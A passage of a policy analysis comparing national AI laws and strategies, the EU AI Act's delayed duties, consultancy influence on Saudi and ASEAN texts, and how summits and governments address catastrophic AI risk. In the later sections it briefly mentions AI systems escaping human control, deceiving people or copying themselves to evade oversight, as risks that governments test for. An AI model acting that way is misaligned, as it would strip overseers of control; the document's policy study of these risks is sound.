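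South Korea borrowed the EU's categories but made the duties much lighter. Its list of high-impact fields resembles the EU's list of high-risk uses, and South Korea also requires human oversight and risk management. But companies only have to try to get a system certified or to assess its effects on people's rights. They can be fined for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a local representative or ignoring a government order, so a company that neglects risk management can be fined only if it also disobeys an order to fix the problem. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, the EU's maximum fine for breaking a high-risk duty is €30 million, at least 1,500 times the Korean maximum. The Korean government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

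Japan, China and the US federal government borrowed neither. Japan is the hardest case for the theory to explain, because it has had a trade agreement with the EU since 2019, as South Korea has since 2011 and Vietnam since 2020. If trade were enough to make a country copy the AI Act, Japan should have copied it too. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose supporters include Amazon and Microsoft, describes "middle powers" as typically liking international coordination but preferring voluntary guidance to strict law. Japan's choice is closer to this approach.

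China imposes heavy duties on AI providers before they release a service, but it did not take these from the AI Act. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and those on generative AI in August 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its law. The rules also serve a different purpose. The AI Act's requirements depend mainly on whether a system could harm a person's safety or rights, whereas China's strictest rules depend on whether a service could influence public opinion. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the AI Act was more likely to spread to China than to the United States because China had already adopted many EU-inspired laws, but they warned that China's existing AI rules left less room for it.

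U.S. states are slightly closer to the EU on AI regulation than the federal government is. CERRE describes the AI laws of California and New York as broadly consistent with the Biden administration's approach. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The EU postpones its own duties

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed two packages of changes to the EU's digital laws, as Lawfare reported. One of them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. This one took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin.

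The Omnibus moved the start date for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that the Omnibus also delayed the rules on watermarking AI-generated content, softened a requirement to train staff in AI and gave some relief to mid-sized companies. The Omnibus also tightened the law by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

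The delay leaves the high-risk duties in the law. But PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from a Polish research institute, describes the law as weakened before anyone had fully implemented it, and lists Poland and Denmark among the member states in favour of deregulation. Companies now have good reason to wonder whether December 2027 is the final date.

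The delay means that countries that modelled their laws on the AI Act are putting them into effect before the EU's main high-risk duties apply. South Korea's law took effect more than 22 months before those duties will. Vietnam gave systems already in use until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance, and both dates now fall before the EU's. These governments did not have to follow the EU's timetable, but they could reasonably have expected to learn from European practice. They will instead have to decide what counts as adequate human oversight without finished European standards or any decisions by European regulators about high-risk systems.

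Companies in countries that followed the EU are also worse off than they might have expected. A Vietnamese company that builds hiring software has to meet high-risk duties at home before its European competitors have to meet them in Europe. It could gain from the head start if the EU keeps to its new dates. If the EU delays again, the company will have complied early with rules that its largest potential market does not yet enforce, and it will probably ask its own government for a delay too.

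The postponement could even make the world's AI rules more alike. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the strictness of the duties in force would have been 9 in the EU, 7 in Vietnam, 5 in South Korea, 2 in Japan and 1 in the United States. If the delay lowers the EU's score to 5, the standard deviation falls from about 3.0 to about 2.2, but the average also falls, from 4.8 to 4. A researcher who measured only convergence could report progress towards common rules in a year when the EU, the main model for those rules, delayed its own.

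### Continued influence or retreat?

The main evidence for continued EU influence is that other countries' AI laws share the AI Act's vocabulary and structure. Governments writing a general AI law now tend to start with questions the Act made familiar, such as which uses are risky, which to ban and what a provider must do before release. South Korea, Vietnam, Brazil and Peru all sort AI by risk in some form. Borrowing this structure also makes later borrowing easier, because a country that already has a high-risk category can add a duty to it with a short amendment, whereas Japan would have to create the category first.

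Kamath and Teevan (2025), in a briefing for the think tank ECDPM, argue that the Brussels effect is "not dead" but evolving. They recommend that the EU act as a partner instead of expecting others to copy it, because countries such as India, Brazil and Japan were developing their own digital rules well before the Omnibus. CERRE similarly recommends that the EU and the middle powers build a common alternative to the American and Chinese models, with more moderate state control and more competition. But a model that other countries help design would be weaker evidence for the Brussels effect, which is supposed to work without their agreement.

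On the other reading, the EU is moving towards the countries it hoped to lead. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* describes a "Washington Pull" towards the more permissive American approach. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European officials that the proposed Omnibus did not go far enough and that relief from tariffs on steel and aluminium would depend on further digital reforms. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to make trade conditional on regulation in this way, but here the US is doing it to the EU. This does not prove that US pressure caused the delay, since the missing standards and the EU's own worries about innovation would have been reason enough.

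The EU's language has changed too. Ramich, Potemkina and Demina (2026), in *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI*, counted key words in official documents. "Trustworthy" appears 127 times in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, but five times in one 2025 strategy and seven in another. "Technological sovereignty" and similar phrases rose from zero uses in 2019 to ten across those two strategies.

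Much of that fall comes from comparing different kinds of text, since guidelines for trustworthy AI were bound to repeat the word. Comparing only strategies is fairer. "Trustworthy" appears twice and "innovation" 65 times in the 2018 Coordinated Plan, compared with 58 and 97 times in the 2021 revision and five and 44 times in the 2025 AI Continent Action Plan. The EU therefore adopted the language of trust in its strategies around the time of the AI Act proposal and has since largely dropped it, though the decline is smaller than the fall from 127 suggests.

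Ramich and colleagues also conclude that all three powers are moving towards stricter ideas of sovereignty and away from ethics and human rights. Their counts support this better for the EU than for China, where "national security" appears most often in the oldest document, from 2017. In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) argue that American, Chinese and European rules are increasingly diverging because each power has a different story about what government is for. This explanation fits the legal categories in the table, but it fits the recent delay less well, because the delay brings the duties in force in Europe closer to those in the United States.

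The two readings mostly describe different stages of policy. The EU still has a large influence on how governments classify AI, but a much smaller one on what they require companies to do. Its influence on practice is almost impossible to measure yet, because the main EU duties have not taken effect. Funcas warns that announcing an ambitious framework and then delaying it damages the EU's credibility, and the behaviour of the countries that followed the EU will be a good test of that over the next year. South Korea may start imposing fines and Vietnam may keep to its deadlines of March and September 2027, in which case EU-style duties will be established abroad before they apply in the EU. Alternatively, both governments may follow the EU again by announcing delays of their own.

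## The part played by companies and consultants

AI companies and consultancies also help governments with AI policy. A consultancy that works for ten governments could make their strategies alike, and a technology company that comments on many drafts could steer them all towards the same light rules. But drafting happens mostly in private, so the public evidence comes from a few cases.

A private body can influence a national text in five main ways, which leave different kinds of evidence:

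| Route | Possible trace in the document | What would prove influence |
|---|---|---|
| Seat on the drafting committee | A list of members | Minutes or drafts showing that a member proposed a passage and the government kept it |
| Response to a consultation | Wording or exemptions that a company wanted | The dated response, with drafts from before and after it |
| Contract to write the draft | An acknowledgement, or a consultancy's usual headings | The contract and the draft that the consultancy delivered |
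| Ready-made framework | The framework's headings and categories | Early drafts or testimony showing that officials started from it |
| Investment deal | Promises that suit the investor, such as cheap power for data centres | Correspondence that makes the investment depend on the promise |

### Seats on drafting committees

In *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, Radu (2021) examined how governments and the private sector shared the work on 12 early strategies, including those of Canada, China, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. Radu found that corporate representatives were "often driving" the drafting, and cited three examples. In South Korea, Chang Byung-gyu, a former start-up entrepreneur and investor, led a committee of 25 private-sector representatives and five officials. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, worked with the team behind Finland's strategy.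 Jérôme Pesenti, whom Radu lists under Facebook, contributed to a British agreement with the AI industry.

Three examples from 12 countries is weak support for "often", and two of the three people were former executives or entrepreneurs, who may have shared the industry's outlook without speaking for any company. There is broader evidence on the councils that governments set up to oversee AI. People from industry generally held at least a third of the seats, and rights groups held fewer in countries such as the United Kingdom and Canada.

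A strategy can favour business without business having written it. The French strategy leaves banking and insurance to the private sector because state involvement there "would be undesirable", yet France had delegated the strategy to one person, the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani. Radu coded only the final texts, which don't show who proposed a passage. Radu also did not test whether countries that gave industry more seats chose lighter rules, and found very few limits on AI in any of the 12 strategies.

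### The ASEAN guide

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which had ten members in 2023, let companies comment on its guide to AI ethics and governance before finalising it. In October 2023, Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* reported that a confidential draft had gone to technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google. An IBM executive welcomed how closely the draft matched voluntary American guidelines on AI risk. Meta and Google did not respond to Reuters.

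ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the final guide on 2 February 2024. Reuters described the draft without reproducing it, so a comparison has to rely on that description:

| | Draft, as Reuters described it | Final guide, from ASEAN (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Risk | Companies assess risks; no category of unacceptable risk | Companies assess risks and choose one of three levels of human involvement |
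| Support for industry | Governments should fund research and development | Governments should invest in research and support start-ups |
| Oversight | A working group on AI | A working group on AI, which may consult industry |
| Future changes | Periodic review | Periodic review "in consultation with industry partners" |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | A warning, with the response left to each country | A warning, with a proposal to adapt the guide to generative AI |

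The main features that suited companies were already in the draft that Reuters saw, so company comments on that draft cannot have put them there. Companies may have seen an earlier version, or their comments may have changed details that Reuters did not mention. Their comments may have led to the promise to consult industry at each review, but the draft could have included that too. Only the draft and the companies' written comments would settle the question.

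All ASEAN policies are voluntary, so the guide's voluntary status is not evidence of lobbying. The EU, like companies, had an interest in the outcome. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada mentions reports that EU lawmakers lobbied some ASEAN members to adopt stricter rules. It considers the guide's hands-off approach unsurprising in a region with such varied laws and levels of development. Senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters that the EU had regulated too soon. LSE's *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation* (2024) also concludes that ASEAN followed its own development interests and did not side with any global power.

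The guide's final wording shows clearer signs of influence from governments than from companies. The four parts of its governance framework have the same titles as the four parts of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a January 2020 text that the guide cites. The guide's definition of AI includes the phrase "real or virtual environments" from the OECD's 2019 definition. Companies could still have influenced ASEAN indirectly, through Singapore. Four of the guide's six case studies come from businesses, including the ride-hailing company Gojek and the consultancy EY, and the other two come from Singapore's government.

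Business involvement became more visible after ASEAN released its guide. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* praised the guide's "light-touch" approach. In March 2024, ASEAN's business bulletin called the guide "business-friendly" and quoted an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that AI could add 10 to 18 percent to the region's GDP. In June, Microsoft was "knowledge partner" for an ASEAN dialogue that promoted the guide. A later bulletin from ASEAN (2024) defended regulation by principles and cited the GDPR as a success, although the GDPR is a binding law with heavy fines and ASEAN's guide imposes no fines.

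### BCG's framework and Saudi Arabia's strategy

In 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published ASPIRE, a framework for national AI strategies. BCG says it developed the six headings that form the acronym while supporting national governments. It also reviewed about 50 strategies and sorted countries into three types. "National enablers", such as the Nordic countries, use AI mainly to improve their own economies and quality of life. "Specialists", such as France and India, build expertise that they can offer abroad. "Industry leaders", such as China and the United States, aim to lead in most areas of AI.

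These headings closely match the *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020), which the Saudi Data and AI Authority published three years earlier. The name "ASPIRE" is also older than BCG's article. *Introducing Saudi Arabia's National Strategy for Data and AI*, a post by the consultancy Access Partnership about the October 2020 launch, gives it as the strategy's nickname but explains two of the letters differently.

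| | Saudi strategy, 2020 | Access Partnership, 2020 | BCG, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ambition | Ambition | Ambition |
| S | Skills | Skills | Skills |
| P | Policies & Regulations | Partnerships | Policy & Regulation |
| I | Investment | Investments | Investment |
| R | Research & Innovation | Regulation | Research & Innovation |
| E | Ecosystem | Ecosystem | Ecosystem |

The Saudi strategy also uses BCG's three types, in the same order, as stages for Saudi Arabia, which is to be a "national enabler" first, then a "specialist" and, after 2030, an "industry leader". All this cannot plausibly be coincidence, but it is unclear who borrowed from whom. BCG may have helped write the Saudi strategy and later published the framework it had used. Or BCG may have taken the framework from the strategy, which was public by 2023.

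The publication dates fit either explanation. The different uses of the three types slightly favour the first. Someone comparing 50 strategies would naturally classify countries, and drafters could easily turn that classification into a timetable, but there is less obvious reason to turn one country's timetable into a classification of the whole world.

BCG's profile of Akram Awad, who is listed first on its article on ASPIRE, says that he has led work on "national data and AI agendas" and advised public-sector leaders in the Middle East, but it names no country. In Gulf News' *For AI to flourish, how about starting with a national framework?*, Awad and two other BCG partners promoted the framework and held up Saudi Arabia as an example, but did not mention any work for its government.

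The documented ties are with Accenture, which says its work with SDAIA included the launch of the office responsible for national data and AI regulations. According to One Giant Leap's *Abdullah Alkhodairi*, a conference biography, the official who leads the Saudi strategy used to work for Accenture. These ties suggest that Accenture contributed to the strategy, but the wording suggests BCG, and both firms may have been involved. The contract for the strategy, if there was one, would be much better evidence than either the ties or the wording.

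Even if BCG wrote the headings, it may not have changed Saudi policy, since most of them cover promises that nearly every government makes. The Saudi strategy's aim to "enact the most welcoming legislation" for AI businesses is more distinctive. That would suit many of a consultancy's corporate clients, but a government seeking foreign investors could easily have thought of it on its own. BCG's advice is also more balanced than its commercial interests might suggest. The firm says that companies benefit most from light-touch laws, but also that regulation is necessary to protect citizens and that wide consultation can keep special interests from having too much influence.

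### Advisers with many clients

Some governments have been open about outside help. In 2018, the British Embassy in Mexico commissioned Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, and C Minds, a Mexican organisation, to write a report to inform Mexico's AI strategy. Germany's aid agency, GIZ, and The Future Society, a non-profit, helped Rwanda's government develop the AI policy it adopted in 2023. These acknowledgements show that the advisers took part, but not what the governments would have written without them. Mexico's case is easier to study than most because the advisers published their report, so researchers can check which of its recommendations appear in the strategy.

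Consultancies and aid agencies also write general handbooks, as the World Bank does. The *Playbook for National AI Strategy and Implementation* (2026), by BCG and Japan's aid agency, JICA, has five pillars (policy and partnerships, competitiveness, skills and finance, infrastructure, and safety and governance) and draws on JICA's experience in Egypt, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. These pillars differ from the six ASPIRE headings, although BCG worked on both. Researchers who looked only for ASPIRE when tracing BCG's influence on national strategies would miss any government that followed the newer playbook.

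The playbook, like the World Bank's handbook, refers governments to the OECD AI Principles. Such shared advice could spread good practice, because a small ministry might never hear about another country's method for checking public AI systems unless an adviser described it.

But advisers can also profit from the needs they identify. BCG scores 73 economies on their readiness for AI and recommends ASPIRE measures to those in the middle groups. The playbook cites BCG's finding that more than 70 percent of the economies are below average on several measures as a sign of the "urgent need" for national strategies. Some consultancies also sell help with the adoption that follows a strategy. McKinsey, for example, is working with HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to help organisations there adopt AI. A firm in that business benefits from any strategy that promotes rapid adoption, whether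 or not it helped write it.

A single adviser could explain only a small part of the similarity among national AI strategies. The 95 strategies form 4,465 pairs. An adviser who had worked on ten strategies would have worked on both members of 45 pairs, or 1 percent. For an adviser who had worked on 30, the figure would be 435 pairs, or about 10 percent. An adviser would need to have worked on 68 strategies to cover half of all pairs. Several advisers with similar frameworks could have a larger effect, although BCG's framework, like the World Bank's, draws partly on existing strategies.

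A study of advisers' influence across many countries would need a record of who advised each government. This would be hard to compile from the strategies themselves, since Radu found that they generally leave out the details of how governments drafted them. With such a record, researchers could test whether strategies with the same adviser are more alike than strategies from similar countries with different advisers. They would also need to check for differences that existed before the advice, since governments may hire consultancies whose views they already share.

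### Investment deals and partnerships

Saudi Arabia struck deals with Huawei, Alibaba and IBM at the October 2020 summit where it launched its AI strategy, Arab News reported in *Saudi-hosted summit examines how AI can deliver positive social impact* (2020). Officials were probably negotiating with these companies while finishing the text. The companies may have asked for a welcoming strategy, or the government may have written one to attract them. The second case would be diffusion through competition if the government was responding to rival countries.

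CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* notes that in 2024 Google committed $1 billion to a data centre in Thailand and Microsoft announced a $2.2 billion investment in Malaysia. ASEAN's hands-off draft already existed in October 2023, so these announcements cannot have caused it, though hopes of such investment might have. Chinese companies were making similar offers.

AI companies have since begun to offer governments broader partnerships. In May 2025, OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, which offers to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. OpenAI is also part of Abu Dhabi's Stargate project, a planned five-gigawatt data-centre complex. King & Spalding's *From Sand to Silicon* lists eight partners: the Emirati firms G42 and MGX, along with OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and SoftBank. The project is too recent to have influenced the Emirati strategy in Radu's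 sample, which dates from 2019 or earlier, but it could influence the next one.

Partnerships between governments and AI companies could make countries more alike in practice, even if their written strategies don't change. Suppose Norland promises strict public oversight of AI and Sudria promises rapid growth, but both run their public services on the same company's models. Their officials would then work with the same safeguards and the same limits on what outsiders can inspect. Both governments might also call the arrangement "sovereign AI" because the data centres would be in their own countries, even though they would depend on a foreign company for the models and the chips.

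## Whether the agreement covers catastrophic risk

Nearly every national AI strategy supports research and ethical use, but countries that agree on these goals may still disagree about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI will cause harm on a very large scale. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three forms of it: AI systems that escape human control and disempower humanity, people who misuse AI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and war between great powers over AI. In 2023, 28 countries jointly acknowledged the dangers of misuse and loss of control. Their own policies range from regular tests of advanced models to almost no mention of these dangers, and few impose legal duties.

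### A four-step scale

A strategy can mention catastrophic risk without committing a government to do anything about it. The scale below separates four levels of coverage and illustrates them with sentences that Norland's government might write.

| Step | What the text must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A named catastrophic risk | "Some experts fear that AI could help terrorists design a virus." |
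| Concern | The government's own view that the risk is serious | "We take this danger seriously." |
| Commitment | A specific action against the risk | "We will test advanced models for this ability." |
| Duty | A legal obligation and a body responsible for enforcing it | "Developers must test their models, and the safety agency may fine those that do not." |

A text counts as covering catastrophic risk only if it connects AI to large-scale harm, so "all AI systems must be safe" scores zero. Weapons and loss of control need separate scores because a government can act on one and ignore the other.

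*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an anonymous comparison of AI rules, uses a similar scale, from 0 for silence to 3 for provisions with enforcement, but has no separate step for concern. Such a step is useful for strategies, because a government that reports other people's fears has not yet taken a position of its own.

### What "safety" and "security" usually mean

The obvious keywords for catastrophic risk have other meanings in policy texts, so counting them could mislead, though it would be much quicker than scoring texts by hand. "Safety" usually means that a product works reliably and does not injure its users. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists it among technical risks, next to robustness, reliability and problems connecting AI to older systems. A law could get full marks under that heading without mentioning biological weapons. "Security" often means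 protecting data or computer systems from hackers.

Suppose 60 of 74 strategies contain the word "safety", while 12 discuss catastrophic risk and nine of those 12 use the word. Searching for "safety" to find the strategies that discuss catastrophic risk would then produce 51 false matches and miss three strategies. One of the three might require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers. Screening is a defence against engineered viruses, but a strategy can require it without using any of the usual terms for catastrophic risk.

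Name changes also make governments' interest in AI safety harder to track. In 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that the network connecting such bodies has also dropped "safety" from its name. The British and American bodies still test advanced models, even though a search for "AI safety" would suggest that governments had lost interest.

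### What the counts show

No one appears to have published a count of how many national AI strategies mention loss of control, biological weapons or extreme risk. Faveri and Bhasin's study of 74 strategies had no code for catastrophic risk, and they suggest adding AI safety frameworks to the codebook in future work. Fifteen strategies received their code for national security, but a government can pursue national security without addressing catastrophic risk, for example by buying drones.

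Gornet and colleagues offer an indirect measure. In their collection of 436 AI ethics documents, about 7 percent contain "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. Their fairness keywords appear in 48 percent. Roughly 70 percent of the AGI documents also mention fairness, so most of them seem to be broad texts rather than specialised warnings.

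Mentions of AGI are a poor measure of whether a document addresses catastrophic risk, however. A charter can mention AGI only to dismiss it, or can warn about engineered viruses without using the term. Many of the 436 documents come from companies, universities and campaign groups rather than governments. The study was also published in June 2024, too early to show whether governments' language changed after the first AI safety summit in November 2023.

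*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined how 684 U.S. federal documents, mostly from 2020 onwards, covered 24 kinds of risk. A language model had scored each document on whether it omitted a risk, mentioned it briefly or set out specific measures against it.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with specific measures |
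|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |

American officials and legislators mostly use "security" and "safety" in their ordinary senses, which a keyword search would not have shown. They discuss catastrophic misuse less often but in more detail. Of the documents that raise weapons and mass harm, 43 percent contain specific measures, compared with 22 percent of those that raise attacks on AI systems. Loss of control is rarely discussed, and only ten documents, or 1.5 percent, contain specific measures against it.

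These figures probably overstate coverage. The collection includes bills that Congress never passed, and the category for weapons also includes cyberattacks of any size. The "dangerous capabilities" category is also broad. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert survey that uses the same categories, defines it to include persuasion and political strategy alongside weapons development and self-proliferation. The automated scoring has known faults. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which presents scores from the same project, warns that the language model misunderstood another category, "governance failure", so badly that its count is unusable. Finally, the results describe only one country, which has more AI developers than most.

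*Most AI governance doesn't govern* covers more jurisdictions but fewer texts. Its 21 texts include the EU AI Act, the declaration from the 2023 summit and several companies' safety policies. They average 0.67 out of 3 on long-term and existential risk, less than a text would get for merely mentioning the topic. Government texts probably average even less, because company policies have some of the highest scores on related risks. Anthropic's policy, for example, scores 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act.

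Countries' preparations vary as much as the texts do. In August 2026, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for risks from advanced AI. The assessment links catastrophic risk to five capabilities. Eleven of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for research and risk modelling, seven for sharing warnings across borders, and five for restricting how developers release and deploy a system. Thirteen of the 24 are high-income countries, so the world as a whole is probably less prepared.

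### Five national texts on the scale

The table applies the scale to one recent text from each of five governments. The American, British and Kenyan texts are national strategies or action plans. On safety, China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 deals mainly with opaque models, false output and biased algorithms, so China's score comes from a separate safety framework. India's comes from its governance guidelines. Using these texts favours China and India, because a text about governance is more likely than a growth plan to discuss severe risks.

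| Text | Weapons and mass harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| United States: AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Commitment | Mention at most |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Commitment | Commitment |
| United Kingdom: AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2025) | Commitment | Commitment |
| India: AI Governance Guidelines (November 2025) | Mention at most | Concern |
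| Kenya: AI Strategy 2025–2030 (March 2025) | Mention at most | Mention at most |

The American plan assigns CAISI to test advanced models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also calls for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, which is close to a requirement. The plan supports research on controlling AI, but mainly because the armed forces need predictable systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, had gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

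China's framework, from a national standards committee, covers the misuse of weapons knowledge and the possibility that AI escapes human control. It recommends measures such as keeping sensitive weapons data out of training material, but companies do not have to follow it. Britain's plan supports the AI Security Institute, which relies on companies' cooperation to test models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology and for the ability to copy themselves.

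India's guidelines list loss of control among a few risks, but their discussion of malicious use is mostly about more familiar problems such as deepfakes. Kenya's strategy focuses on infrastructure, data and research, with supporting work on governance, skills, investment and ethics. None of these headings is about catastrophic risk.

No text in the table imposes a duty concerning catastrophic risk. All five governments had signed the same declaration about that risk in 2023, before any of these texts came out, but signing it did not lead them to make similar commitments at home.

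### From Bletchley to New Delhi

That declaration came from the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. As the summit series continued, its texts gained wider support but covered severe risk less.

| Text | Who supported it | Content on catastrophic risk | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Concern about "catastrophic harm", misuse and loss of control; a promise to cooperate on research | None of the leading AI powers |
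| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | The G7, including the EU | Voluntary steps for developers, covering weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models | China and India are not G7 members |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | A commitment to work out when a model's risks would be "severe" without safeguards | China attended but did not sign |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | None directly; it notes the earlier summits' work on safety | The United States and the United Kingdom |
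| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | Secure and trustworthy AI in general terms; voluntary initiatives | None of the leading AI powers |

The Hiroshima code appeared two days before the Bletchley summit and is more practical than the summit's declaration. Its 11 actions for developers include looking for dangerous abilities before and after they release a model. But the G7 addressed the code to companies and cannot punish those that ignore it.

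The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises. Ministers named two abilities that would make a model severely dangerous: helping people without state backing to make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. They hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready by the Paris summit. Sixteen companies also promised to set their own thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They included the Chinese company Zhipu, although China's government did not sign the ministers' statement.

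The Paris statement contained no thresholds. Its main subjects were access to AI, sustainability, jobs and public-interest projects. The two governments that refused to sign, Britain and the United States, had nearly opposite complaints. Britain said that the statement did not deal adequately with national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Coding both refusals as "rejects common AI rules" in a study would hide this difference.

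Countries converged rapidly on signing the summit texts, with support growing from 28 countries in 2023 to more than 80 in 2026. The texts' language on catastrophic risk strengthened from concern at Bletchley to commitment at Seoul, then weakened to little more than a mention. The growing number of countries may partly explain the weakening. A text for 80 countries has to interest governments that are mostly worried about access to computing power, and each additional government can object to the wording.

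China has also begun to build its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to found in Shanghai in July 2026. According to the World Internet Conference, the chair of the accompanying conference called for early warning, emergency response and international mechanisms for managing crises. These proposals are more specific than anything in the New Delhi declaration, but a chair's statement does not bind the participating countries.

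### The EU's duty on systemic risk

The EU has turned this concern into law. Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model falls in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and then assess and reduce their systemic risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers, and the maximum fine is the same as for breaking the high-risk duties.

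A code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply. It lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most large American developers signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they comply.

Some wording from voluntary international texts entered the introductory text of this binding law within about a year. Recital 110 refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration. Its passages on weapons and self-replicating models closely follow the Hiroshima code, and it cites "international approaches" as a source.

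Companies that sell the largest models in the EU have to control systemic risk even where a member state's strategy never mentions it. A count of strategies would miss this duty, but counting it as a separate decision by each member state would be just as misleading, since it is a single law.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Most of the developers that would have to act on any global agreement are American or Chinese. The two governments have refused common rules but have made several narrower agreements.

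In 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva that May, had gone badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting "a mismatch" because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. In 2026, during President Trump's visit to China, the two countries' leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*.

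When President Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he called for AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. On the scale, this is a commitment, though its value depends on what each side is willing to report.

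The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If American officials adopt the new name, researchers will no longer be able to treat it as a sign of concern about AI that surpasses humans, because it could also appear in documents about ordinary software, such as programs for processing tax returns.

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). After returning from the talks, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's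 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The nuclear and military agreements address the danger of war. Neither deals with terrorists who use AI to make a virus or with a model that escapes its developer's control. The safety channel could cover both, but it has no published duties and no independent body supporting it.

### Old templates or real disagreement?

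One explanation for the gaps in national strategies is that the documents they were based on are too old. The OECD's principles and UNESCO's recommendation both came out before ChatGPT and before most governments had heard of "frontier" models. Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 51 date from 2022 or earlier. The usual headings were research, skills, data and ethics, so a drafter who followed them would have had no heading for catastrophic risk.

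If this explanation is right, newer texts should cover the subject more often, and some do. India's 2025 guidelines and China's 2025 framework both discuss loss of control, which received no comparable attention in India's 2018 strategy or China's 2017 plan. The OECD's 2024 update, which calls for ways to shut down harmful systems, also fits the explanation. But age cannot be the whole explanation. Britain's 2021 strategy already took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", so other drafters could have included the idea. Kenya published its strategy in 2025, 16 months after signing the Bletchley Declaration.

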